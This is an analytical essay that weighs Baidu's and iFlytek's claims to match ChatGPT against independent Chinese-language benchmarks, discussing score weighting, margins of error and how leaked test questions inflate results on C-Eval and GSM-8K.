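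CNN's reporters tried both chatbots at the end of the year, each in its main language. Ernie did better on recent news. It correctly reported that China had removed its defence minister and that the actor Matthew Perry had died, whereas GPT-4 relied on information from April 2023. The reporters found little difference between them on simple tasks, such as writing an email asking for a pay rise or planning a week of healthy lunches. Answering questions about recent news depends more on fresh data than on ability, and most capable chatbots can write a polite email, so these prompts were too easy to show which model was better.

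### Equal in Chinese?

A much better test came from the University of Hong Kong's business school in January 2024. *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024), an evaluation of language models in Chinese, compared 14 models through their APIs. The team, led by Professor Zhenhui Jiang (蒋镇辉), used more than 1,700 questions and instructions to test general language, subject knowledge and safety. The language tests covered writing, summarising, translation, reasoning and role-play, and the subject tests used school and university exam questions. To test safety, the team made harmful requests, some with tricks to get around the model's safeguards, and marked the replies.

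At least three people marked each open-ended answer on a seven-point scale. For the reasoning questions and exams, the team counted correct answers instead. The researchers then converted all the scores to marks out of 100. They set the weights in the table by averaging the opinions of nine specialists from mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States.

| Area (weight) | Ernie 4.0 | GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview |
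|---|---|---|---|
| General language (40.56%) | 80.03 | 80.60 | 82.59 |
| Subject knowledge (32.22%) | 73.07 | 65.79 | 67.82 |
| Safety (27.22%) | 68.25 | 59.00 | 67.25 |
| Weighted total | 74.58 | 69.95 | 73.66 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a later model than the GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI released it about three weeks after Li's October speech, so nobody can fault Li for failing to match it. The June snapshot is the fairer comparison, and Ernie beat it by 4.6 points.

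Safety accounts for 2.5 points of that lead, more than half, and exams account for 2.3. GPT-4 did better on general language, which reduces the lead by 0.2. Safety scores depend at least as much on how a developer has chosen to tune a model as on what the model can do. Without them, and with the other weights kept in the same ratio, Ernie's lead over the June GPT-4 shrinks to 2.9 points, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo stays at 0.9. The researchers warned that such small differences may not be statistically significant. They placed Ernie, GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen 2 in the top tier, and the June GPT-4 one tier below.

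Most of the school questions came from the 2023 entrance exams for senior secondary school, which the team chose because developers had had little time to train on them. GPT-4's June snapshot could hardly have trained on exams from that summer, but Ernie 4.0 came out in October and could have. Ernie beat that snapshot by 12.5 points on the school questions but by only 2.1 on the university ones, many of which came from unpublished papers. A leak of the school questions would produce this pattern, but so would legitimate training on many Chinese textbooks, and the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

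蒋 and colleagues suggested that questions with a Chinese background, especially in geography, history and philosophy, may have favoured the Chinese models. That explains only part of the gap, because in the school exams Ernie led the June GPT-4 by one point in geography and ten in history, but by about 26 in physics and 25 in chemistry. Ernie's strength in Chinese culture was clearer in writing, where only Ernie and Tongyi Qianwen could compose *ci*, a classical form of verse whose lines must fit the pattern of a named tune.

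The team also had a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo judge more than 19,000 pairs of answers on four of the language tasks. It converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Ernie got 1040 and the June GPT-4 got 1048, so each should beat the other about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo got 1391, which implies that it would beat Ernie in about 88% of comparisons. But the judge rated GPT-3.5 Turbo above GPT-4, and the researchers suspected that the judge favoured answers like its own.

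A similar doubt applies to a less flattering result from SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark that university researchers in China developed. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo led Ernie 4.0 by more than four points on it in April 2024. The SuperCLUE team put 2,194 questions to 32 models and had four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo itself, mark the answers. When the team checked the marks on 100 questions by hand, they agreed with human judgement about 94% of the time. This suggests the marking was generally reliable, but an average over four judges could still hide some bias in one of them.

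SuperCLUE also tested programming, which the Hong Kong team left out, and this may explain part of the difference between the two results. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding concluded in his newsletter, ChinAI, that a significant gap remained between GPT-4 Turbo and the best Chinese models even in Chinese.

On the narrowest reading, Baidu's claim holds up fairly well. In Chinese, excluding programming, Ernie 4.0 was about as good as the GPT-4 that customers could use in October 2023, and level with GPT-4 Turbo or up to a few points behind it. The evidence for this is grade 4, much stronger than anything Baidu presented on stage. However, the Hong Kong report identifies OpenAI's models by dated snapshot but lists Baidu's only as "ERNIE-Bot4.0". Baidu could have improved the model between the speech and the test, so the results cannot show exactly how good it was on 17 October.

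### Equal overall?

Li's Chinese sentence was about Ernie's overall level, and the evidence for that is less favourable. The Hong Kong team ran a companion test in English on 16 models. HKU Business School (2024) announced that only GPT-4 Turbo scored above 80, and attributed the weaker results of most Chinese models to training data that was mostly in Chinese. HKU Business School's *China-U.S. Competition in Large Language Models* ranked Ernie 4.0 fifth, the highest of the Chinese models. It finished slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2 but below GPT-4. This was a respectable result for a model designed mainly for Chinese, and an improvement on June, when Ernie 3.5 scored below ChatGPT on MMLU.

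In April 2024 Tsinghua University published SuperBench, a comparison of 14 models it carried out with the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory. SCMP's *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* reported that Ernie 4.0 was one of the two best Chinese models, but that GPT-4 and Anthropic's newer Claude 3 led in several areas. The researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese models and the best foreign ones in writing code and in carrying out tasks in realistic settings.

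The Chinese news site Huanqiu gave a more favourable account of the same test. Its article *清华大模型报告* (2024) reported that Ernie had come first in understanding Chinese, in reading comprehension and in safety, and joint first with Claude 3 in mathematics, where the GPT-4 models came fourth and fifth. It described Ernie as close to the best international models. As in June 2023, the individual results may all have been correct, but the article concentrated on the ones Ernie had won.

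Any overall score depends on how much weight the tester gives to each language and task. Someone who wrote only in Chinese and never programmed could reasonably have called the two models equal. But GPT-4 was sold around the world and programmers used it heavily, so a claim of overall equality has to include English and code. Ernie 4.0 did not meet that standard, even in tests that universities in Hong Kong and Beijing designed.

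### Equal "in any aspect"?

The version of the claim that spread in English is the easiest to refute, because one clear exception is enough. The Hong Kong test found several, even in Chinese. The language scores of Ernie 4.0 and the June GPT-4 are given below by task.

| Task, in Chinese | Ernie 4.0 | GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 79.64 | 82.90 |
| Creative and other writing | 71.15 | 70.06 |
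| Translation | 77.98 | 79.76 |
| Summarising | 84.44 | 77.55 |
| Conversation over several turns | 98.93 | 96.07 |
| Following instructions | 84.29 | 84.29 |
| Logic and reasoning | 80.00 | 76.25 |
| Responding to an imagined situation | 70.43 | 77.93 |
| Role-play | 73.45 | 80.60 |

Ernie won four tasks, lost four and tied one. Some of the margins were small. On the 80-question reasoning test, Ernie answered only three more questions correctly than GPT-4. GPT-4's leads of more than seven points in role-play and imagined situations are harder to dismiss. These tasks require a model to adopt a character or work out what a person in a given situation needs, and the researchers judged OpenAI's models clearly ahead of the Chinese ones at both.

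OpenAI would also have been wrong, based on the same table, to claim that GPT-4 was at least as good as Ernie in every respect, since GPT-4 trailed by almost seven points on summaries. Two models of similar strength will nearly always each be better at some tasks, so a company that claims to match a rival "in any aspect" is almost certain to be wrong, even when its model is very good.

Baidu made a similar claim in March 2025, when it said that Ernie 4.5 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in text generation, citing several benchmarks, according to Fortune (2025). It had already said that it would make its Ernie models open-source from 30 June that year, after DeepSeek and Alibaba had won over developers by releasing theirs.

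## iFlytek's dated promise and the state-linked rankings

iFlytek, a speech-technology company based in Hefei in eastern China, set itself a public deadline for overtaking ChatGPT. It launched its Spark model, also called SparkDesk, on 6 May 2023. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, promised that Spark would pass ChatGPT in Chinese and match it in English by 24 October. When the day came, he announced that it had done both.

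### The promise

Liu demonstrated Spark live, asking it to assess a student's essay, write company emails and make up stories from spoken prompts. "We aim to exceed ChatGPT's capabilities in Chinese language by October 24," he said (Zhao, 2023, *China's iFLYTEK unveils AI model, vows to excel ChatGPT by October*). He added that Spark was already better than ChatGPT at generating text, answering knowledge questions and doing maths in Chinese.

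He also admitted that Spark was still behind in English, Jiang reported in *iFlytek launches large language model SparkDesk*. Liu Cong of the company's research institute was more frank about the technology in general, and listed flaws such as muddled facts and invented history.

Liu's promise had a date, which made it easier to check than Robin Li's remark that Ernie was "two months behind". But Liu left open which ChatGPT he meant and who would decide whether he had kept his promise. Free users got GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers could choose GPT-4. Jiang reported that the target was the "current version", which excluded OpenAI's later improvements but didn't specify which model to compare. Neither Zhao nor Jiang mentions a test or a judge.

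### The October announcement

On 24 October Liu presented Spark 3.0 at a company event in Hefei. Cao reported in *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* that the model had beaten GPT-3.5 in six abilities in Chinese, including text generation, reasoning, maths and coding, and scored about the same on 48 tasks in English. Caixin's *Iflytek Says Its Upgraded AI Model Outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* (2023) also gives GPT-3.5 as the comparison. iFlytek had therefore chosen an easier target than GPT-4. Liu acknowledged this, saying Chinese models still had a "real gap" with GPT-4, which he hoped to challenge in the first half of 2024. A week earlier, Li had declared that Ernie had closed that gap.

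Some coverage omitted the distinction. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023) quotes Liu as saying only that Spark was "stronger than ChatGPT", and names his source, a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research. Guoyan is linked to the State Council's Development Research Center, a think tank under the Chinese cabinet.

The institute does not appear to have published the report's full text, its questions or its scoring rules. China Daily lists seven dimensions that Liu said were used to judge the model's core capability: the four abilities above, language understanding, knowledge questions and "multimodal ability", meaning work with images or sound as well as text. The six abilities in the comparison were probably all of these except multimodal ability, because GPT-3.5 worked only with text. None of the news reports gives a score for either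 model. iFlytek unveiled Spark 3.0 on the day it cited the results, so the institute must have tested the model before its release, with the company's help.

This is grade 2 evidence, and weak even for that grade. When Baidu claimed in June that Ernie had surpassed ChatGPT, it at least named three public benchmarks, and some of the scores were published.

### What an outside test found

The University of Hong Kong team that tested Ernie 4.0 through its API in January 2024 also tested Spark 3.0 and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. 蒋 and colleagues reported these scores for Chinese.

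| Area (weight) | Spark 3.0 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| General language (40.56%) | 72.61 | 72.96 |
| Subject knowledge (32.22%) | 66.67 | 33.17 |
| Safety (27.22%) | 66.61 | 62.72 |
| Weighted total | 69.06 | 57.35 |

Spark won by almost 12 points overall, and nearly 11 of them came from the subject exams. But GPT-3.5's exam results look odd. It got 25.7% of the school questions right, about what you would expect from random guessing if each had four options, and 40.6% of the university questions, which should have been harder. In the newspaper test that Baidu cited in June, ChatGPT had scored 51.7 on C-Eval, also a multiple-choice test in Chinese. GPT-3.5's low score in Hong Kong may be partly due to something other than lack of knowledge, such as answers in a form that the marking did not recognise.

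The two models tied in general language. GPT-3.5 scored higher on seven of the nine tasks, though three of those leads were under a point. Its biggest lead was in multi-turn conversation, where it scored 92.1 to Spark's 76.4. Spark was much better at summarising and answered 12 more of the 80 reasoning questions correctly. In writing, where Liu had claimed a lead since May, Spark scored 67.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 67.8.

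iFlytek roughly kept the Chinese half of its promise, if "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5. Spark had drawn level in language and was probably ahead in exam knowledge and reasoning, but not in everything iFlytek listed. The Hong Kong test in Chinese did not include coding. The only evidence for the English half is the company's statement about 48 tasks.

These results also fit Liu's caution about GPT-4. Spark trailed GPT-4's June snapshot by eight points in general language, and its total was less than a point behind only because it did much better on safety.

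The caution did not last long. On 29 January 2024 Liu presented Spark 3.5, which the company said beat GPT-4 Turbo in language, maths and coding, according to Live Science's *New Chinese AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics* (2024). Caixin's *Iflytek Challenges OpenAI With New Version* (2024) reported that on 27 June, three days before Liu's deadline for catching GPT-4, iFlytek said Spark 4.0 matched GPT-4 Turbo overall. By its own account, iFlytek had met its second deadline too, and against a stronger model than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-4o, in May.

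### Three rankings and three winners

iFlytek could also point to a ranking by a research centre at Xinhua Institute, the think tank of the state news agency Xinhua. The centre tested chatbots twice in 2023 and got a different Chinese winner each time.

Xinhua Institute's *人工智能大模型体验报告* (2023), an "experience report" on large AI models published in June, tested eight models on 300 questions between 22 and 26 May. A hundred questions covered basic abilities (language, images and steering users away from harm), and another hundred covered "IQ" (common sense, specialist knowledge and logic). Fifty covered "EQ" (handling emotions and relationships), and fifty covered office work for people such as journalists, lawyers and designers. Experts scored each answer from one to five, with five meaning that it could be used without changes.

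GPT-4 came first with 1,246 marks out of 1,500, and GPT-3.5 second with 1,148. Ernie led the Chinese models with 1,112, followed by Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen with 1,020 and Spark with 1,010. The centre's totals for the two GPT models do not match their four part scores, which add up to 1,256 for GPT-4 and 1,163 for GPT-3.5. Every other model's part scores add up correctly. The errors seem to be in the IQ scores, because the same document gives GPT-3.5's as 355 in one place and 340 in another. Ernie's IQ score of 378 is higher than both figures, so the errors do not change the order.

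The centre did print some of its questions with all eight answers, so readers can judge them. One required a response of fewer than 100 characters about alcohol without using 酒, the character for it. GPT-4 managed this. GPT-3.5, Ernie, Spark and the other three Chinese models all used the character, and Vicuna, a small open-weights model, replied in English.

By August the centre had changed almost every part of its test. Xinhua Institute's *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023) covers 500 questions and eight Chinese models, but no OpenAI model. The centre now compared the models with a team of educated people who answered the same questions and could consult reference materials. The judges, who included professors, company heads and online commentators, marked the answers independently. Researchers from Peking University also took part.

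| | Xinhua, June | Xinhua, August |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 500 |
| Compared with | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna | educated people |
| Weighting | every question equal | different weights by topic |
| Ernie | 1,112 (1st of the Chinese models) | 1,010 (2nd) |
| Spark | 1,010 (3rd) | 1,013 (1st) |
| Tongyi Qianwen | 1,020 (2nd) | 935 (7th) |

Spark finished three points ahead of Ernie and one point behind the humans. Its lead over Ernie came mainly from the questions about office tools and new ideas, where it scored 15 points higher. Spark also led by two points on IQ, while Ernie led by nine on basic abilities and five on EQ.

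The winner therefore depended on the weights, which are hard to follow. The centre wrote that it had put more emphasis on basic abilities and IQ, but those parts had 275 of the 500 questions and supplied only 327 of Spark's points, about a third. The 75 EQ questions supplied another third, although they barely separated the models, which all scored between 335 and 346 on EQ.

The August rules also marked wrong answers more generously. On questions with one correct solution, a correct answer earned four marks, or five with an explanation, and a wrong answer that showed some reasoning earned three. In June, Zhipu's ChatGLM had calculated that a 270-page book had 3,900 pages, an answer that would have earned three marks out of five under these rules.

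Ma (2023), in *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models*, reported Spark's first place and the two parts it had won, but not the size of its lead. The centre concluded that Chinese models had improved markedly since June. They may well have, but the two sets of scores cannot show it, because the questions, judges and weights had changed and no OpenAI model was in both tests. The August ranking also cannot show whether Spark was on course to pass ChatGPT.

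In a ranking from about the time of the first Xinhua test, CLUE, the group behind the SuperCLUE benchmark, had a third winner among the Chinese models, that of the security company Qihoo 360. iFlytek came second, and both were behind GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude, the South China Morning Post reported. Xinhua's centre did not test Qihoo's model in June, when Ernie came first, and ranked it fifth after adding it in August. CLUE planned to update its ranking monthly, and by 11 May it had received more than 20 applications to have models tested, according to its translated announcement (CLUE, 2023).

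### How large a lead has to be

Some of these differences in rank could be luck, because any test includes only a sample of the possible questions. Suppose two models each answer about 70% of questions correctly, and each takes a separate test of 300 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.65 percentage points. The gap between the scores reflects both errors, so its standard error is √(2.65² + 2.65²), or 3.74 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.3 points. Two equally good models could therefore easily score 73% and 68%.

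Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin of error on the gap between their scores. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can create a gap. If the results of two 70% models were independent, they would differ in this way on about 126 of the 300 questions. Real models tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, they would differ on only about 63, and the standard error of the gap would be √63 / 300, or 2.65 points, which reduces the margin of error to 5.2 points.

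*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that testers publish these question-by-question differences and their standard errors whenever they compare models. Xinhua's centre published only totals, but a rough estimate is possible for June. If marks typically varied by about one point around a model's average, and the correlation was again 0.5, the margin of error on the gap between two totals would be 1.96 × √300, or about 34 marks. Ernie's lead of 92 over Tongyi Qianwen is well outside that, GPT-3.5's lead of 36 over Ernie is borderline, and the ten-mark gap between Tongyi Qianwen and Spark is too small to rank them. Spark's three-point lead over Ernie in August is also far too small to separate the two, even with 500 questions.

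Test results depend on chance in the answers as well as in the choice of questions, because chatbots usually vary their answers. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this method, together with giving the models the same questions, can reveal differences several times smaller. Human judges also add variation, and in both reports the centre acknowledged that its results were partly subjective.

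### What state affiliation implies

A state body may have a reason to want Chinese models to do well. In the introduction to its June report, Xinhua Institute called AI a race that China must win in its pursuit of technological self-reliance. This stated interest is a reason to examine its methods closely, just as Casetext's business interest in GPT-4 was a reason to scrutinize the bar exam result.

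But it does not show that the results were rigged. The same report ranked both OpenAI models above every Chinese one. Foreign models also led in several areas of SuperBench, which Tsinghua University ran with a state-backed laboratory in 2024. State testers who simply wrote down what suited national policy would probably not have published these results.

The choice of which models to test is a more realistic worry. The centre left out OpenAI's models in August, which guaranteed that a Chinese company would come first however the judges scored the answers. It gave no reason for the change, though there may have been an innocent one, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Either way, iFlytek could advertise a first place it had won without competing against its main rival.

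Guoyan's link to the cabinet also doesn't show that it was good at testing AI. It is an economic research institute, and in 2023 testers largely had to devise their own methods. China did not issue its national standard on metrics and methods for evaluating large models (2025) until 28 February 2025. Guoyan may have tested Spark carefully, and the Hong Kong results suggest that its conclusion was not far wrong. But the Hong Kong team described its questions, weights and marking scales, so readers could spot GPT-3.5's strange exam scores and allow for them. Outsiders could not have found a similar flaw in Guoyan's test if it had one.

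## C-Eval and the effect of leaked test questions

In June 2023, Baidu cited a newspaper test in which Ernie 3.5 beat GPT-4 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The same month, ChatGLM2, a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, overtook GPT-4 on C-Eval's public leaderboard. The organisers kept most of the answers secret, which made cheating harder but not impossible. The weight the ranking deserves depends on how much leaked questions can raise a score and whether anyone would notice.

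### How C-Eval worked

In May 2023, Huang, Bai and colleagues published *C-EVAL*, a benchmark of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle school physics to the licensing exams for doctors and tax accountants. They argued that translating an English benchmark would not be enough, because it would leave out the Chinese law, history and culture that Chinese users ask about. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

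The team published the answers to only 1,606 of the questions. Of these, 260, five per subject, serve as solved examples for few-shot prompts, and 1,346 let developers check their progress. The other 12,342 form the test. A developer downloaded these questions, ran its model on them and uploaded the answers to C-Eval's website, which returned a score.

At launch only GPT-4 averaged above 60%. The table compares it with two other models from the launch and with ChatGLM2, submitted on 25 June. The last column shows scores on "C-Eval Hard", a subset of eight difficult subjects in maths, physics and chemistry.

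| Model | Science and engineering | Social science | Humanities | Other | Average | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 64.4 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 68.7 | 54.9 |
| ChatGPT | 52.9 | 61.8 | 50.9 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 41.4 |
| MiniMax | 40.6 | 60.3 | 56.6 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 27.3 |

ChatGLM2's lead over GPT-4 came mostly from the humanities, while GPT-4 stayed ahead in science and on the hard subjects. MiniMax, the best Chinese model when C-Eval launched, similarly beat ChatGPT in the humanities but scored little better than guessing on the hard subjects. Even at face value, ChatGLM2's first place reflected more knowledge of China than GPT-4 had, rather than better reasoning.

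### Who ran the tests

An asterisk on C-Eval's *Leaderboard* marks the models that the C-Eval team tested itself. Users submitted the answers for the rest. In the second half of July the leaderboard listed 32 models. The team had tested 11 of them, all in mid-May, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and both versions of Claude. Six of the top seven entries were user submissions, all except GPT-4.

A submitter had several advantages over OpenAI, which had no part in the test of its own model. The submitter could try different prompts and see the score before deciding whether to publish it. The website received only a list of answers, which did not show whether the named model had produced them without help. GPT-4's score is therefore grade 4 evidence, an outside test through an API, while ChatGLM2's is a weak example of grade 3.

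C-Eval withheld its answers, but models could still have seen the questions in training. Huang and colleagues knew this was a risk, so they avoided the national exams, which many websites reproduce. They instead used mock exams and exams from individual schools and universities, taken mostly from PDF and Word files, which are harder to turn into clean training text than web pages. About 2,000 questions came from a site that does not offer them to the public for free.

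But most of the mock exams were freely available online, and the C-Eval team presumably took many of its answers from the same documents. Some developers were also collecting PDFs, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that gathered text from web pages and PDFs to train its Aquila2 models, according to *Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A developer could therefore train on C-Eval questions and answers without visiting C-Eval's website. A developer who wanted to cheat could also have paid people to solve the test.

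### What a leak does to a score

If a model has true accuracy *a* and has memorised a share *m* of the test, it scores *a* + *m*(1 − *a*), because it also correctly answers the memorised questions it would otherwise have missed. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised 30% of the test scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, or 72%.

Leaked questions inflate weaker models' scores more, because those models have more wrong answers to correct. A leak of 30% of the questions lifts a model that would have scored 40% to 58%, but one that would have scored 80% only to 86%. If every developer trains on the same leaked questions, the weaker models appear to catch up.

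The formula also gives the size of leak needed to explain a score. A model that matched GPT-4 on C-Eval would reach ChatGLM2's 71.1% by memorising 7.7% of the test, or about 950 questions. A model at ChatGPT's level would have to memorise 37%. These figures are not evidence that ChatGLM2 had seen any of the questions.

### Training on the test deliberately

The formula assumes that a model perfectly recalls whatever it has memorised. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (November 2023), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested this by deliberately leaking benchmarks to four small models. They first trained the models on the practice questions supplied with MMLU, the English-language exam benchmark. Those questions come from other tests. They then trained the models on the practice questions for all their benchmarks, added the exact prompts used in testing, and finally added the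 test questions themselves. These are the MMLU scores.

| Model (weights) | No leak | MMLU practice questions | All practice questions and prompts | Test questions as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 24.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 52.3 |
| phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 42.9 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 75.1 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 billion) | 26.5 | 43.1 | 48.3 | 87.3 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | 43.0 | 51.6 | 56.0 | 96.3 |

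Meta's largest original LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, scored 64.5% without training on leaked questions. Three of the four small models scored higher than that after training on the test.

All four models had been trained on every test question, but they memorised different amounts. Applied to the last two columns, the formula suggests that GPT-Neo had memorised about a quarter of the test and LLaMA-2 about 92%. LLaMA-2 gained much less on GSM-8K, the school maths benchmark, where a model must work out a number instead of picking a letter. Its score rose from 13.0% to only 37.6%, even with the test questions in its training data. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as C-Eval may therefore be especially easy to inflate.

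Training on the benchmarks' practice sets also raised scores in Chinese. GPT-Neo had trained on very little Chinese, but its score on a Chinese reading test rose from 24.2% to 48.6% after this training. Training on practice questions could also lower scores on other tests. LLaMA-2's GSM-8K score fell from 13.0% to 2.4% after it trained only on MMLU's practice questions.

These are extreme cases, because Zhou and colleagues took finished models and trained them further on concentrated test material. They could not afford to train a model from scratch with leaked questions mixed into its data. A model would probably memorize a few thousand questions less well if they were scattered among trillions of words.

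### Training for the exam without the questions

A developer can also raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, without using any from the test. Wei, Zhao and colleagues showed how well this works in *Skywork* (October 2023). They were building Skywork-13B, a Chinese-English model, for the Chinese company Kunlun. They took an early version trained on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and trained it on one billion more from a collection of school exercises, national exam questions and similar material.

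The model's C-Eval score rose from 28.3% to 50.8%, and its GSM-8K score from 6.9% to 40.7%. It did better than a version trained on about three trillion tokens of general text without the exam collection, but it became worse at predicting ordinary English and Chinese web pages.

Wei and colleagues used a milder form of the same method on the finished Skywork-13B, which scored 60.6% on C-Eval. They defended the method by arguing that exam questions and their solutions are human knowledge like any other, but warned that it makes comparisons between models unfair and can lead readers to overestimate what a model can do. A sudden rise on C-Eval could therefore mean that a model had improved, had been trained on exam material, or had been trained on leaked test questions. ChatGLM2-6B, the small version of ChatGLM2, scored 51.7% in June, while its predecessor of the same size had scored 38.9% in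 May. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation applies.

### The leak in Aquila2

Wei and colleagues also looked for signs that other developers' models had been trained on GSM-8K. They needed the models' weights because their method uses the probability that a model assigns to each successive token in a text. The "loss" is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is low when the model predicts the text well.

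"Skywork: A More Open Bilingual Foundation Model" compared each model's loss on GSM-8K's test questions, its practice questions and imitations written by GPT-4. A model that has seen none of these should have about the same loss on all three. Training on the practice questions, which the benchmark's makers supply for that purpose, lowers a model's loss on them. A loss on the test questions well below the loss on the imitations suggests that the test has leaked.

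| Model (developer) | Test questions | Practice questions | Imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B (Meta) | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B (Kunlun) | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (Tsinghua and Zhipu) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Baichuan2-13B (Baichuan) | 1.09 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-14B (Alibaba) | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B (BAAI) | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.29 |

Several Chinese developers had apparently trained on the practice questions or something very like them. OpenAI had disclosed doing the same with GPT-4. Only Aquila2-34B had a much lower loss on the test questions than on the imitations. If the losses use natural logarithms, as they usually do, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 46% on the test questions and 28% on the imitations. Qwen-14B's gap was in the same direction but much smaller.

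Kunlun was a competitor of BAAI, but BAAI confirmed the leak. In a note on the model's download page, BAAI said that all 1,319 GSM-8K test questions had been in a collection of more than two million maths samples recommended by a team it had often worked with. The team had removed duplicates and checked quality, but had not looked for test questions. BAAI withdrew Aquila2's GSM-8K score and began searching all two trillion tokens of its training data for other tests. It had found no questions from MMLU or CMMLU, another Chinese exam benchmark. The note does not mention C-Eval.

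The admission is convincing because it was embarrassing for BAAI and fits the losses Wei and colleagues measured. It also shows how test questions can leak without anyone intending to cheat. Outside data arrived in bulk, and everybody who handled it assumed a routine check was enough.

A different check would probably have missed the leak. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a check in which a model is given the beginning of a problem and must produce the next five tokens exactly, from five different starting points. Aquila2-34B succeeded from at least four starting points on none of GSM-8K's 1,319 test questions, but did so on 370 of 3,000 test questions from MATH, a harder benchmark. Baichuan2-13B did so on 123 of the MATH questions and ChatGLM2-6B on 41. Unless BAAI had replaced Aquila2-34B's weights by then, the GSM-8K result shows that a model can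 train on an entire test set and still not recite it, so a clean result on this kind of check is weak evidence that there was no leak.

Testers can also check for leaked multiple-choice questions by reordering the four options. Reordering does not change which option is right, so a model that was not trained on the question is unlikely to give the original order a far higher probability than the other 23. If it does, the question was probably in its training data. Like the loss comparison, this check needs the model's probabilities, which a tester can always get from downloaded weights but often not from an API. OpenCompass, a Chinese evaluation platform, later offered a tool that compares practice, test and reference questions much as Wei and colleagues did.

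### Rewriting the maths test

The most direct way to test for memorisation is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, did this for GSM-8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new test, GSM1k, which contains 1,205 problems written by people without help from any language model. The test cost about $180,000 to create.

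If the new problems were harder than the old ones, scores would fall even without memorisation, so the company compared the two sets in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. The new test was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier. The company initially kept the new test private, though it had to send the questions to developers' APIs to test closed models.

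The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, from GSM-8K to GSM1k. The usual prompt includes five solved problems from GSM-8K's practice set. The alternative prompt uses examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

| Model (developer) | Usual prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat (01.AI) | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| phi-2 (Microsoft) | −6.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Meta) | −6.2 | −2.3 |
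| Yi-34B-Chat (01.AI) | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL (DeepSeek) | +3.1 | −6.4 |

Inflated scores appeared in both Chinese and Western models. A Chinese model had the largest drop, but small models from Microsoft and Meta had drops nearly as large. The study found drops most consistently in Microsoft's Phi family and the models of the French company Mistral. It covered few Chinese models, so it can't show whether the problem was more common in China. The drop for Yi-34B-Chat, the larger of 01.AI's two models, was also just within the range that chance could produce.

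The strongest models scored about the same on the new problems, including GPT-4, even though it had memorised old coding problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspected that such models can solve school maths whether or not they have seen the questions. The weaker models also did more than repeat memorised answers, since phi-2 still solved half of the new problems.

DeepSeek's result shows that this method can miss signs of leaked questions when only the usual prompt is tried. With that prompt, its model scored only 18.7% on GSM-8K, probably because the marking program did not recognise the form of most of its answers. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM-8K and more than six points lower on the new test.

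A drop also does not prove that the test leaked. Models that were more likely to produce GSM-8K's exact text tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by training on similar problems, or by saving many versions during training and releasing the one that scores best. Whatever the cause, the published score overstates how well the model handles new questions. The problem continued with later models, and The Decoder reported that the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell sharply on newly made tests.

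### Open questions and user votes

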